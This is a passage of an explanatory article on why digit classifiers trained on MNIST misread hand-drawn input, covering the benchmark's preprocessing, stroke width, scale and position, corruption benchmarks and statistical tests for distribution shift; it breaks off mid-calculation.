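# Why image classifiers misread hand-drawn input: stroke width, scale and alignment

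## How benchmark digits are prepared and how a user's drawing differs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Since the 1990s researchers have tested such programs on handwritten digits, most often on MNIST, a benchmark of 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels and showing one digit from 0 to 9. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, recommend it to people who want to try learning methods on real data without spending much effort on preprocessing. Little effort is needed because they had already prepared the images so that nearly every digit has the same height and sits in the middle of its frame. A classifier learns from 60,000 of the images, the training set, and its developers then count its mistakes on the remaining 10,000, the test set.

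Measured by test error, MNIST is nearly solved. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) averaged the outputs of 35 networks and got 23 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, an error of 0.23%, compared with roughly 0.2% for human readers. *Single-Qudit Quantum Neural Networks for Multiclass Classification* (2025) reports best accuracies of 99.84% or higher, and according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers now widely regard MNIST as too easy.

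Several public web pages let visitors draw a digit and have a classifier of this kind identify it. The small network behind *MNIST Digit Recognizer* reads 98.5% of the MNIST test digits correctly, which is about 150 mistakes in 10,000. The people who build such pages evidently don't expect visitors' drawings to be read as reliably as the test digits. *CV Lab 3* (2026) advises visitors to draw large, in the centre of the box and with a thick stroke, because small or off-centre digits are harder. *MNIST Interactive Demo*, whose network scores about 97.5% on the test set, warns that a visitor's handwriting may differ from the training data and that recognition may suffer.

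This advice is odd from a human point of view, because a person reads a small 7 in the corner of a box as easily as a large one in the middle, and a thin 7 as easily as a thick one. The tips cover scale (the size of the character relative to the frame), alignment (its position, slant and rotation within the frame) and stroke width (the thickness of the line, in pixels of the image that reaches the classifier). A moderate change in any of these leaves the digit the same but can change the classifier's answer. The explanation depends on both what the classifier computes and how the makers of MNIST prepared the images.

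### From pixels to ten scores

The classifier takes 784 numbers as input, one for the darkness of each pixel in the 28×28 grid. It outputs ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, treats building such a classifier as similar to fitting a curve to data points. One chooses a formula with adjustable parameters, then tunes the parameters on labelled examples until the outputs match the labels.

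The simplest usable formula is a weighted sum. If x₁ to x₇₈₄ are the pixel values, then

score for digit k = bₖ + wₖ,₁x₁ + wₖ,₂x₂ + … + wₖ,₇₈₄x₇₈₄

A linear classifier for the ten digits has 784 weights and one constant per digit, or 7,850 parameters in total. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) measured a 12% error for this classifier on MNIST. Each weight applies to one pixel. If the sevens in the training set nearly always have ink at a certain spot in the top bar, training gives that pixel a positive weight for "7". If the same seven is moved down five pixels, its bar falls on pixels whose weights were fitted to something else.

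A fully connected network computes such sums in layers. Each unit in a middle ("hidden") layer takes its own weighted sum of all the inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, and the next layer takes weighted sums of the results. The network in *MNIST Digit Recognizer* first averages the pixels in 2×2 blocks, which leaves 196 numbers, then has 100 hidden units and ten outputs, for 196 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 20,600 weights. Finally, a softmax converts the ten scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which demonstration pages usually display as the classifier's confidence.

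LeCun and colleagues lowered the error considerably, to 4.7%, by adding a hidden layer of 300 units. But they point out that the network would train just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same fixed way, because its design contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. Nothing in the design makes a shifted digit count as the same digit, either. They say a large enough fully connected network could in principle learn this, but it would need a very large number of examples to cover the possible variations. MNIST provides few such examples because its digits are centred.

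A convolutional network (CNN) builds some of this in. LeNet-5, the CNN in the same 1998 paper, begins with filters of 5×5 pixels. A filter is a set of 25 weights and a constant, and the network computes the same weighted sum at every position of the image. The result is a new grid, a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs, say a stroke ending or a corner. LeNet-5 has six filters in this first layer, so the layer needs only 156 parameters although it makes 122,304 connections. The next layer averages each feature map in 2×2 blocks, which makes the exact place of a feature matter less. After another round of filtering and averaging, the last layers combine everything into ten scores. LeNet-5 made 0.95% errors on the MNIST test set, and 0.8% when the training set also included 540,000 randomly distorted copies of the digits. (Training on altered copies goes by the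 name of augmentation.)

The terms "invariant" and "equivariant" describe what convolution does and doesn't provide. Let T be a shift of an image x, such as three pixels to the right. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) defines a function f as invariant to T if f(Tx) = f(x), so that the output stays the same, and equivariant if f(Tx) = T f(x), so that the output shifts with the input. Finding the centre of a digit, an example from *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026), is an equivariant task because the right answer moves with the digit, whereas naming the digit is an invariant task.

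A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, except for effects at the image border. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) describes how to make a network invariant to shifts by stacking equivariant layers and finishing with an operation that discards positional information, such as summing over all positions. LeNet-5's later layers instead attach separate weights to separate positions in the shrunken feature maps, so its tolerance of shifts is partial and must come partly from training. The design guarantees even less for scale and stroke width. A filter that responds strongly to the end of a two-pixel-wide line may not respond at all to the end of a six-pixel-wide line.

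### The MNIST recipe

The digits come from two collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. NIST had intended the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. That split made an awkward benchmark because the employees wrote much more cleanly, so LeCun and colleagues mixed the two collections. They put the digits of the first 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, then added employees' digits until each set had 60,000, with no writer appearing in both. They used only 10,000 of the test digits, which became the standard test set.

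The published description of the image processing takes a few sentences and leaves out a lot, and nobody had kept the exact procedure. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed it by writing candidate versions of the code, matching the output against the real MNIST images and studying the worst mismatches. In their final version the largest difference at any pixel is typically one grey level out of 255, once they allow for a one-pixel shift in about 0.25% of the images. Putting the two accounts together, the recipe runs as follows:

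1. Start from a NIST image of 128×128 pixels, each either black or white, and crop it to the digit.
2. Scale the digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels, by the same factor in both directions so that its proportions survive. Most digits are taller than they are wide and end up 20 pixels high. A 1 stays narrow.
3. Let the scaling produce grey levels. Each new pixel covers a patch of the old image, and its value is the share of that patch with ink on it, so pixels along the edge of a stroke come out grey.
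4. Find the centre of mass of the ink, which is the average position of all pixels weighted by their intensity, and move the digit by whole pixels until this point lies in the middle of a 28×28 frame.

The horizontal coordinate of the centre of mass is Σ x·I(x,y) / Σ I(x,y), where I(x,y) is the intensity of the pixel at column x and row y. The vertical coordinate is calculated the same way, with y·I(x,y) in the numerator. This point generally differs from the middle of the bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the digit. A 7 has much of its ink in the top bar, so its centre of mass lies above the middle of its box, and centring by mass places the digit slightly lower than centring by bounding box would. LeCun and colleagues note that some methods, particularly those that compare an image with stored examples, make fewer errors on the benchmark when the digits are centred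 by bounding box.

The recipe closely controls scale and position but not stroke width. In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019) measured the shapes of the digits and attributed the variation in MNIST's stroke widths to differences between pens, how hard people pressed, and the scaling in step 2. Digits written small were magnified more, which also thickened their strokes. Heights vary little, except among the few digits that were wider than they were tall.

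Yadav and Bottou also found a rounding error in step 4 that leaves the average centre of mass of an MNIST digit half a pixel away from the true centre of the frame. They report that a classifier trained on correctly centred images does substantially worse on the standard test set, but they give no figure for the loss. Half a pixel is less than 2% of the width of the frame, and people who draw on a screen will routinely miss the centre by much more.

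### What the test score measures

Developers keep the test set apart from the training set because a classifier could otherwise score perfectly by memorising its examples, as Hanada explains. They use the test set to estimate what LeCun and colleagues call the error rate "in the field". The estimate is good only if images in the field come from the same source as the test images. If they do, the only uncertainty is statistical, and with 10,000 test images an error rate near 1% is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

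A high MNIST test score shows that a classifier can read handwriting from people whose digits it wasn't trained on. But those people all wrote on paper for NIST, and their digits went through the same four steps as the training images. The test set contains no digit seven pixels high and none in a corner, so two classifiers could agree on all 10,000 test images, and get the same score, but disagree completely on small digits or on digits in corners.

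This is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A visitor's drawings follow a different distribution from MNIST digits, and the 98.5% figure applies only to MNIST digits.

Results in use might also be disappointing because researchers have tuned their methods to the same 10,000 test images for so long that published scores overstate accuracy. Yadav and Bottou checked this using their reconstruction, which recovered the 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had never distributed. Classifiers did slightly worse on these digits. The error of a LeNet-5 variant rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, that of a fully connected network with 800 hidden units from 1.61% to 2.02%, and that of ResNet-18, a more modern CNN, from 0.41% to 0.51%. These increases are far too small to explain why a classifier misreads a visitor's first few drawings.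 Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shifting data distribution is "far more dangerous" than overuse of a test set, but their experiment measured only the overuse, so evidence about shifts has to come from other work.

A real shift can also be harmless. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of methods for detecting shifts, found one between MNIST's own training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and those in the test set are more open and better centred. A statistical test separated the two sets with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the study's check for harmful shifts classed the difference as harmless. To explain why a classifier misreads drawings, a difference between them and MNIST digits must therefore be of a kind and size that changes the classifier's scores.

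### The same brush at three sizes

Suppose a page has a 280×280-pixel canvas and a round brush 20 pixels wide, and a visitor draws a digit three times, at heights of 200, 70 and 260 pixels. The page has to turn each drawing into a 28×28 image. It can shrink the whole canvas by a factor of ten, which is easier, or follow step 2 of the MNIST recipe by cropping the drawing to its bounding box and scaling it to a height of 20 pixels.

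| Height on the canvas | Whole canvas shrunk: height | Whole canvas shrunk: stroke width | Cropped and scaled: height | Cropped and scaled: stroke width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 7 | 2.0 | 20 | 5.7 |
| 260 | 26 | 2.0 | 20 | 1.5 |

Shrinking the whole canvas keeps the stroke at 2 pixels in each drawing, but the classifier still receives digits of different heights. Only the first drawing is as tall as an MNIST digit. The second fills a quarter of the frame's height, and the third, if centred, leaves a one-pixel margin above and below. *CV Lab 3* shrinks the whole canvas and then keeps only the central 24×24 pixels, so a digit 26 pixels high would lose its top and bottom rows, and with them half the thickness of any horizontal stroke there.

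Scale also affects alignment, because a small drawing can end up farther from the centre than a large one. In a frame of 28 rows, a digit 26 pixels high has three possible vertical positions, and a digit 7 pixels high has 22.

Cropping and scaling gives all three drawings the correct height but different stroke widths. The new stroke width is 20 × (brush width) / (height on the canvas), which for the second drawing gives 20 × 20 / 70 ≈ 5.7 pixels. Scaling multiplies height and stroke width by the same factor, so it can't change the ratio of stroke width to height, which was 10% in the first drawing, 29% in the second and 8% in the third. No choice of scale gives the second drawing both a height of 20 pixels and a stroke of 2. If the digit is an 8, it has three horizontal strokes, one above the other, and at 5.7 pixels each they take up about 17 of the 20 rows. Less than three rows remain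 for both holes together, and grey edge pixels will fill part of those.

Rescaling the digits to the same size therefore makes their stroke widths differ. The scans behind MNIST were rescaled in the same way, but presumably over a narrower range, since people filling in a form seldom write one digit almost four times as tall as another. People drawing on a canvas with a fixed brush have no reason to avoid such differences in size.

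*MNIST Digit Recognizer* crops each drawing by default and has a button that turns cropping off, so a visitor can try the same drawing both ways. *Recognize Handwritten Digit 95% Accuracy* follows the MNIST procedure, scaling the drawing's bounding box to 20×20 and placing its centre of mass in the middle of the 28×28 frame. According to the accompanying note, accuracy on live drawings is still somewhat below the 95% in the title because a mouse, unlike a pen, draws a line of constant thickness. The note gives no measurement, but the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) reports that a CNN trained on MNIST correctly read only about 90% of digits drawn on a tablet after MNIST-style preprocessing.

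## How the loss of accuracy is measured

A CNN that correctly classifies 99% of the MNIST test digits but only 90% of one person's tablet drawings has lost nine percentage points of accuracy. The cause can't be determined from these two scores alone. The strokes may be too thin, the digits may be too small, or the person may write an unusual 4.

Researchers measure the loss of accuracy in two ways. The first is to alter every image in a labelled test set in the same way and count how many more mistakes the classifier makes. The alteration causes the extra mistakes, because nothing else has changed, but a digit shifted by software may not resemble one that a person drew in the wrong place. The second is to test the classifier on handwriting collected from new people. This handwriting is real, but the pens, writing habits and scanners also differ, so a drop in accuracy has many possible causes.

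### Altered copies of the MNIST test set

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) made fifteen altered copies of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Each copy has one type of corruption, an alteration that leaves the digit's label unchanged. Four corruptions move or reshape the digit: translation (a shift), scaling, rotation and shear (a slant). The other eleven are two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, brightness, fog, spatter, a stripe of inverted pixels down the middle, dotted lines, zigzags, and "Canny edges", which replaces the strokes with their outlines. None of the fifteen simply makes the strokes thicker or thinner.

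Mu and Gilmer started with 31 candidate corruptions. Each had to lower the accuracy of various models, leave the digit recognisable to a person, and be something a classifier could plausibly meet in use. They checked that the digits were still recognisable by inspecting the images themselves. They also wanted a broad set, so they dropped candidates that looked alike or caused similar losses.

Mu and Gilmer tuned the strength of each corruption until it exposed weaknesses in the CNNs of the time, so the size of a loss partly reflects the strength they chose. Their baseline, a simple CNN trained on unaltered digits, correctly classified 99.22% of the clean test images, 96.01% of the scaled ones, 93.73% of the rotated ones and 56.33% of the translated ones. Translation lowered accuracy more than ten times as much as scaling did, but that ratio doesn't measure the relative importance of position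 and size, because a smaller shift would have lowered accuracy less and a larger change of scale would have lowered it more.

The measured loss also depends on the size of the frame. *TASTE* (2026) describes a test in which blank padding enlarged every MNIST training and test image to 64×64 pixels, so that a shifted digit stayed inside the frame. A CNN trained on these images lost accuracy when digits were rotated, but not when they were shifted. A statement like "CNNs lose 43 points when the digit moves" is therefore incomplete without the distance moved, the frame size and the images used in training.

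Mean accuracy also depends on which test sets it includes. The baseline's published mean of 91.21% covers the fifteen corruptions and the clean test set. The mean for the corruptions alone is 90.68%. Translation and Canny edges account for 55% of all the errors, and the baseline averages 95.1% on the other thirteen corruptions.

Including unaltered images in a test set can make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. Castro and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 on ordinary digits and tested it on a mixture in which two thirds of the digits had either a local swelling or several small breaks in the stroke. Accuracy fell from 98.95% to 95.33%, a loss of 3.6 points. The other third of the digits were unaltered, so the whole loss came from the altered digits, whose accuracy fell by about 5.4 points.

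Results on benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. *RECAP* (2026) also reports results on "MNIST-C", but its version is a different set. It has fifteen corruptions, including snow and frost, at five strengths each, and is adapted from a benchmark for photographs.

### Error relative to a reference model

In a plain average of accuracies, a few very hard corruptions can outweigh all the others. ImageNet-C, an earlier benchmark of altered photographs, deals with this by comparing each model with a reference model, one corruption at a time. Let E(c) be the tested model's error rate on corruption c, and B(c) the reference model's error rate on the same images. The corruption error is

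CE(c) = E(c) / B(c)

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over all corruptions. A value below 1 means that the model makes fewer errors than the reference.

A model with fewer errors on clean images can get a low CE even if the corruption costs it as many points as it costs the reference. Relative corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting the error rates on clean images:

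relative CE(c) = (E(c) − E(clean)) / (B(c) − B(clean))

Mu and Gilmer used their baseline CNN as the reference and tested five other models. Three were CNNs with adversarial training, on images with small pixel changes computed to cause errors. The fourth, ABS, classifies a digit using a generative model of what digits look like. The fifth was a capsule network, which uses groups of units meant to represent both the presence and the pose of a part. All five had lower mean accuracy than the baseline, between 77.6% and 82.5%. The capsule network had the lowest mean accuracy and a relative mCE of 5.31, so by this measure corruption increased its error more than five times as much as the baseline's.

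Under translation, however, the capsule network did better. Its error rate rose from 0.61% to 36.27%, while the baseline's rose from 0.78% to 43.67%. Its relative CE is therefore (36.27 − 0.61) / (43.67 − 0.78) = 35.66 / 42.89 ≈ 0.83. The same calculation for some of the other corruptions gives:

| Test images | Baseline CNN, accuracy | Capsule network, accuracy | Capsule network, relative CE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
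| Clean | 99.22% | 99.39% | |
| Translation | 56.33% | 63.73% | 0.83 |
| Scale | 96.01% | 96.26% | 0.98 |
| Rotation | 93.73% | 93.51% | 1.07 |
| Shear | 97.68% | 98.37% | 0.66 |
| Canny edges | 67.17% | 78.47% | 0.65 |
| Fog | 91.68% | 16.31% | 11.0 |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 19.67% | 42.0 |

More than half of the capsule network's poor overall score comes from brightness. The network does fail badly there, but the ratio is so large because the network's loss is divided by the baseline's, which is only 1.9 points. Over the four corruptions that move or reshape the digit, the capsule network's average relative CE is 0.88, slightly better than the baseline. Fog doesn't occur in drawings on a blank canvas, so a developer who chose between these two networks by overall score would probably pick the worse one for badly placed drawings.

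Papers also define mCE differently. *ODF-Net* (2026) defines it as 100 minus the mean accuracy in per cent, without normalising by a reference model, and notes that these values aren't comparable with normalised ones.

### A corruption benchmark for Tamil characters

In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) applied the normalised measure to handwritten Tamil, using a database of 90,950 character images in 156 classes by 753 writers. They took nine networks that other researchers had trained on photographs, trained each further on Tamil characters, and tested it on ten corruptions at five strengths. In a five-fold cross-validation, they divided the images into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using a new network trained on the other four.

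The nine networks have similar accuracies on clean images, from 95.7% to 97.8%, but their mCE values range from 0.75 to 1.85, relative to VGG16-BN, a large CNN of an older design. The table shows five of the nine. Its last column gives approximate values, recalculated from the published accuracies without two of the ten corruptions.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without Gaussian and shot noise |
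| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| VGG16-BN (reference) | 97.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 1.85 | 0.97 |

The wide spread in mCE comes mostly from two kinds of random noise, Gaussian and shot. At a medium strength of Gaussian noise, ConvNeXt still classifies 97.81% of the characters correctly, while MnasNet classifies 0.66% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among 156 classes. When both kinds of noise are excluded, ShuffleNet matches ConvNeXt, and EfficientNet does better than both. Accuracy on clean images clearly doesn't predict how well a network handles noise, but these results are only weak evidence that ConvNeXt would handle unusual handwriting better.

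The benchmark's results are even weaker evidence about size and position, because none of the ten corruptions moves, rotates or resizes the whole character. The corruption called "scale" shrinks the 64×64 image to as few as 8×8 pixels and then enlarges it back to 64×64, so the character keeps its original size but loses detail. The two mildest settings, 128 and 64 pixels, don't reduce the resolution at all. The benchmark does include a stroke-thinning corruption designed for handwriting, so it tests one of the three differences between drawings and benchmark images.

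### Handwriting from new people

In the cross-validation, images by the same writer could appear in both the training and the test set. Preethi and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they kept all the writing of 226 people out of training, and they repeated it three times with different people. They compared the results with a split of the same proportions that mixed the writers. Each network's mCE is a ratio to VGG16-BN, which has an mCE of 1 in every test however many characters it misreads. ConvNeXt's mCE was 0.81 in both cases. EfficientNet's rose from 0.88 to 1.14, which moved it from better than VGG16-BN to worse, and MnasNet's rose from 2.08 to 2.65. New writers therefore changed the ranking somewhat, but these ratios don't measure how much accuracy any of the networks lost.

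Classifiers lose little accuracy when only the test images are new. On the 50,000 recovered MNIST test digits, which Yadav and Bottou released as part of a dataset called QMNIST, classifiers lost only a fraction of a percentage point, and their accuracy ranking stayed nearly the same.

*Kannada-MNIST* (Prabhu, 2019) tests a change of writers first, then a change of collection method. Prabhu asked 65 native speakers of Kannada, a southern Indian language with its own digits, to fill in a grid of 1,280 digits each. He collected the grids in Bangalore, cut up the scans and centred every digit in a 28×28 frame by its centre of mass, as in MNIST. When he split the images at random, so that each person's digits could appear in both the training and test sets, a CNN scored above 99%. For a harder split, he used a CNN trained on MNIST to check how well each person's 0, 3 and 7 matched the MNIST digits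 they resemble (the Kannada 0 looks like a 0, and the Kannada 3 and 7 look like a 2). He kept the eight people with the worst matches for testing, and a CNN trained on 47 of the others read about 97% of the eight people's digits correctly.

The second test set, Dig-MNIST, contains 10,240 digits written by eight volunteers in Redwood City, California, many of whom had never seen the script before. They wrote on smaller sheets of a different paper, and Prabhu scanned them on a different machine. The same CNN classified 76.2% of these digits correctly. The digits went through the same procedure as the training digits, so centring can't be the main explanation for the 21-point drop. The unfamiliar script, the pen, the paper and the scanner could all have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects. In a smaller set by a single writer, where the CNN scored 83.7%, Prabhu looked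 at the misread images and found stray pixels and broken strokes in many of them, which he suspects explain the errors.

The digits in ARDIS, a collection from Swedish church records, differ even more from MNIST's. Priests wrote them between 1895 and 1970 with dip pens, in several styles of handwriting. ARDIS includes 7,600 digits in MNIST's format, with 1,000 of them reserved for testing. A CNN trained on MNIST correctly read 99.2% of the MNIST test digits but only 58.8% of the ARDIS ones. The same design trained on ARDIS digits read 98.6% of the ARDIS test digits, which shows that the old digits are legible at 28×28 pixels. *An End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Modern and Historical Handwritten Numeral Strings* (2020) attributes most of the errors to handwriting styles that MNIST lacks, and also mentions the large variation in size and slant. It also reports and corrects wrong labels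 in ARDIS, which cause correct readings to be counted as errors.

Several of the most recent tests of this kind use Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. Thapa and Karki (2026), in *Barnamala*, trained small networks on DHCD, a standard benchmark of 46 Devanagari characters on which the best models now score above 99.7%. They then tested two of the networks, without further training, on CMATERdb, a set of Devanagari digits from different writers, paper and scanners. The first network, which was trained partly to match the outputs of several larger networks (distillation), read 76.6% of the digits correctly. The second, trained on labels alone, read 62.7% correctly, although the two were tied on DHCD. The 14-point gap may be partly due to a difference in training data rather than distillation, because the second network had trained only on DHCD's digit images.

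Thapa and Karki found a much larger gap on NHCD, a Nepali set with the same 46 characters. Their network, Barnamala, classified 78.9% of the NHCD images correctly. MallaNet, which is sixteen times as large and about as accurate on DHCD, classified 24.0% correctly. Both networks failed almost completely on four pairs of consonants that Indian and Nepali writers form differently. This part of the loss is unrelated to stroke width, size or position, so rescaling or centring the images would not correct it.

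Barnamala's accuracy on new digits also varies a lot between collections. It correctly classified 95.8% of the digits in NHCD, 79.3% in a third collection and 76.6% in CMATERdb. Each figure applies to one classifier on one collection, so none of them is a general measure of accuracy on new handwriting.

Sometimes at least a few of the factors that a new test set combines can be identified. USPS, a set of digits from the US Postal Service, is often paired with MNIST in such experiments. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) shows that USPS digits fill a substantially larger part of the frame than MNIST digits do. Castro and colleagues found that the USPS digits had already been straightened, with a remaining slant of only about one degree either way. A classifier trained on MNIST and tested on USPS is therefore given digits that are both larger and more upright, and a single accuracy figure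 doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each difference.

### How many digits, and from how many people

All these percentages come from samples. If a classifier misreads a share e of n independent test images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

e ± 2 √(e(1 − e) / n)

If a person draws 60 digits and the classifier misreads six, the measured error rate is 10%, give or take about 8 percentage points. That sample is large enough to show that the classifier does worse on the drawings than on a benchmark where its error rate is 1%, but too small to show that a thicker brush lowered the error rate to 5%.

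Comparisons become much sharper when both classifiers read the same images. Yadav and Bottou count only the images on which exactly one of the two is wrong. Say classifier A alone misreads a of the images and classifier B alone misreads b. Then A is worse than B, with 95% confidence, if

a − b ≥ 1.7 √(a + b)

In one example, classifier A makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 images and classifier B makes 170. The confidence intervals for their error rates, 2.0% and 1.7%, overlap. But if A alone is wrong on 40 images and B alone on 10, the difference of 30 exceeds the threshold of 1.7 × √50 ≈ 12, which is enough to conclude that B is more accurate. The same kind of comparison can be made with one classifier, between each image and its altered copy. Newly collected handwriting has no such paired images, which is another reason its results are harder to interpret.

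When many corruptions are tested at once, some differences can look large by chance. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026) compared a new training method with a standard one on ten altered versions of a set of handwritten letters. The new method did better on seven, with its largest gain on thickened strokes, tied on one, and did slightly worse on two, including thinned strokes. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the ten differences was statistically significant. If only the result for thickened strokes had been reported, the new method could have appeared to handle stroke width better.

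The formulas above assume independent images, and digits by one person aren't independent. If a classifier misreads one of a writer's 7s, it will probably misread others. For Dig-MNIST, where n is 10,240, the formula gives an interval of less than one point either way, but that interval applies only to the eight people who wrote the digits. Eight other volunteers might have produced a quite different score, and more images from the same eight wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. The standard MNIST test set has the same problem to a lesser degree. Yadav and Bottou traced its images to their writers and found that just 48 Census employees wrote 4,999 of them. High-school students wrote the other 5,001, and most of the errors occur on the students' digits.

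Mistakes can also be counted per digit or per task. In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) assembled 10,000 US postal codes from QMNIST digits, using a single writer's digits for each code. A CNN that misread 0.83% of single MNIST digits got 2.99% of the codes wrong. If mistakes were independent and equally likely for every digit, it would get 1 − (1 − 0.0083)⁵, or about 4.1%, wrong. Wagstaff attributes the lower error rate partly to the mix of digits, since postal codes contain few 8s and 9s. Mistakes that cluster in a few writers' codes would also lower the rate. A visitor who enters a five-digit number will still see failures several times as often as the single-digit score suggests.

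### Testing whether drawings differ from a benchmark at all

After its experiment with tablet digits, *Machine learning with neural networks* raises the question of whether one's own digits differ from MNIST in anything besides line thickness. This question can be answered with a two-sample test, but not with accuracy. The test takes two sets of measurements, such as the slants of 500 benchmark digits and 500 drawings, and estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise if both sets came from the same source.

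Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly for this, so Castro and colleagues first reduce each digit to five measurements: stroke width, stroke length, slant, overall width and overall height. Slant is the angle of shear that would make the digit upright, and they calculate it from how the ink's horizontal position changes with its vertical position. For width and height, they fit a parallelogram that leans with the digit, because an upright box would make a narrow, slanted 1 count as wide. They don't measure position, which hardly varies in MNIST. Tests on drawings from an uncropped canvas should include it, for example as the distance from the centre of mass to the middle of the frame.

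The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two digits as a number between 0 and 1. *Failing Loudly* uses

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two sets of measurements and σ is the median distance among all the digits. Identical digits have similarity 1, and very different ones have similarity close to 0. For m benchmark digits x₁ … xₘ and n drawings y₁ … yₙ, the estimate is

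MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums run over all pairs with i ≠ j, and the third over all pairs of one benchmark digit and one drawing. The result is the average similarity within the benchmark plus the average within the drawings, minus twice the average between the two groups. If both groups come from the same source, the three averages differ only by chance, and the result is close to zero.

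In a small example that uses only stroke width, two benchmark digits have widths of 2 and 3 pixels, and two drawings have widths of 5 and 6 pixels. The median distance between pairs is 2.5. The similarity within each group is exp(−1/2.5) ≈ 0.67, and the average similarity between the groups is about 0.065, so MMD² ≈ 0.67 + 0.67 − 0.13 = 1.21. A permutation test checks whether 1.21 is large by regrouping the same four digits in every possible way and recalculating MMD² each time. The other two groupings, {2, 5} with {3, 6} and {2, 6} with {3, 5}, both give negative values. The real grouping has the largest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3. This is the smallest p-value possible with three groupings, so four digits can never give a significant result, however different they look. With four digits in each group, there are 35 groupings, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

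When the test uses several attributes, slant in degrees would dominate the distance because it covers a larger numerical range than stroke width in pixels. Castro and colleagues avoid this by giving the kernel a separate width for each attribute, proportional to that attribute's standard deviation. They used the test to compare computer-generated digits with the MNIST test set, using 10,000 images from each source. For a generator with only two adjustable inputs, MMD² was 0.0089 and the p-value was below 0.0001. Two generators with 64 inputs gave p-values of 0.19 and 0.31, so the test found no significant difference. Their digits could still differ from MNIST's in ways that none of the attributes captures.

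A simpler alternative tests each attribute separately. For each group, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes the share of digits below each value of the attribute, then takes the largest gap between the two groups' curves. With five attributes, the Bonferroni correction requires at least one p-value below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 to conclude that the groups differ. In the experiments in *Failing Loudly*, separate tests did about as well as MMD. They also show which attribute differs, which is useful for a web page.

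The best results in that study came from applying the separate tests to the classifier's output probabilities, without using any measured attributes. Smaller shifts take more images to detect. When the study combined moderate rotations, translations and zooms, this method detected the change in 60% of trials with 50 new images and in 90% with 1,000. For small changes, including translations of 5% of the frame, the figures were 23% and 70%. These rates are averages across MNIST and a set of small photographs, and they include trials in which only some of the new images had changed.

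A detectable difference may still be harmless, as with the sixes in MNIST's own training and test sets. *Failing Loudly* therefore uses a second classifier, trained to tell benchmark images from new ones, to select the new images it most confidently recognises as new. A person labels those few images, and the original classifier's accuracy on them shows whether the shift is harmful. The study found that this requires labelling only a thousandth to a hundredth of the sample. A developer with 10,000 unlabelled drawings could begin by labelling the 100 that look least like MNIST.

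## Why position and alignment matter

Translation lowered the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's baseline CNN on MNIST-C by 43 points, and rotation lowered it by more than five. The drop from translation is particularly surprising because a CNN applies the same filters at every position. A fully connected network doesn't, so it is the simpler case to start with.

### One weight per pixel

Consider a single row of pixels and a hidden unit that computes a weighted sum of them. If the image moves one pixel to the right, pixel i takes the value that pixel i − 1 had before. As long as no ink leaves the row, the sum changes from Σ wᵢxᵢ to

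Σ wᵢxᵢ₋₁ = Σ wᵢ₊₁xᵢ

Moving the image one pixel to the right has the same effect on a unit's output as moving all its weights one pixel to the left. The output stays about the same only if neighbouring weights are about equal wherever there is ink. Training on centred digits does nothing to make weights equal over distances much larger than the strokes vary in position from one training digit to another.

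The problem is worse near the edges of the frame. Each training update changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of its pixel. The corner pixels of MNIST images are blank, with a value of zero, so their weights stay close to their random starting values. A digit drawn in a corner puts its ink on these pixels.

*Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (Erden, 2026) tested a classifier that describes each digit by the points where its outline changes direction. The classifier isn't a conventional neural network, but it also relies on absolute position. It read 87.4% of centred MNIST digits correctly, and a shift of one or two pixels reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy then fell smoothly as the shift grew, faster for vertical shifts than for horizontal ones.

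### A 7 centred by the wrong rule

Three pixels is an easy mistake to make, even for a page that centres every drawing. Take a 7 that consists of a horizontal bar, 12 pixels wide and 2 high, above a vertical stem, 2 pixels wide and 18 high. Its bounding box is 20 pixels high, so the middle of the box is 10 pixels below the top. The bar has 24 pixels of ink, on average 1 pixel below the top, and the stem has 36, on average 11 pixels below the top. The centre of mass is therefore

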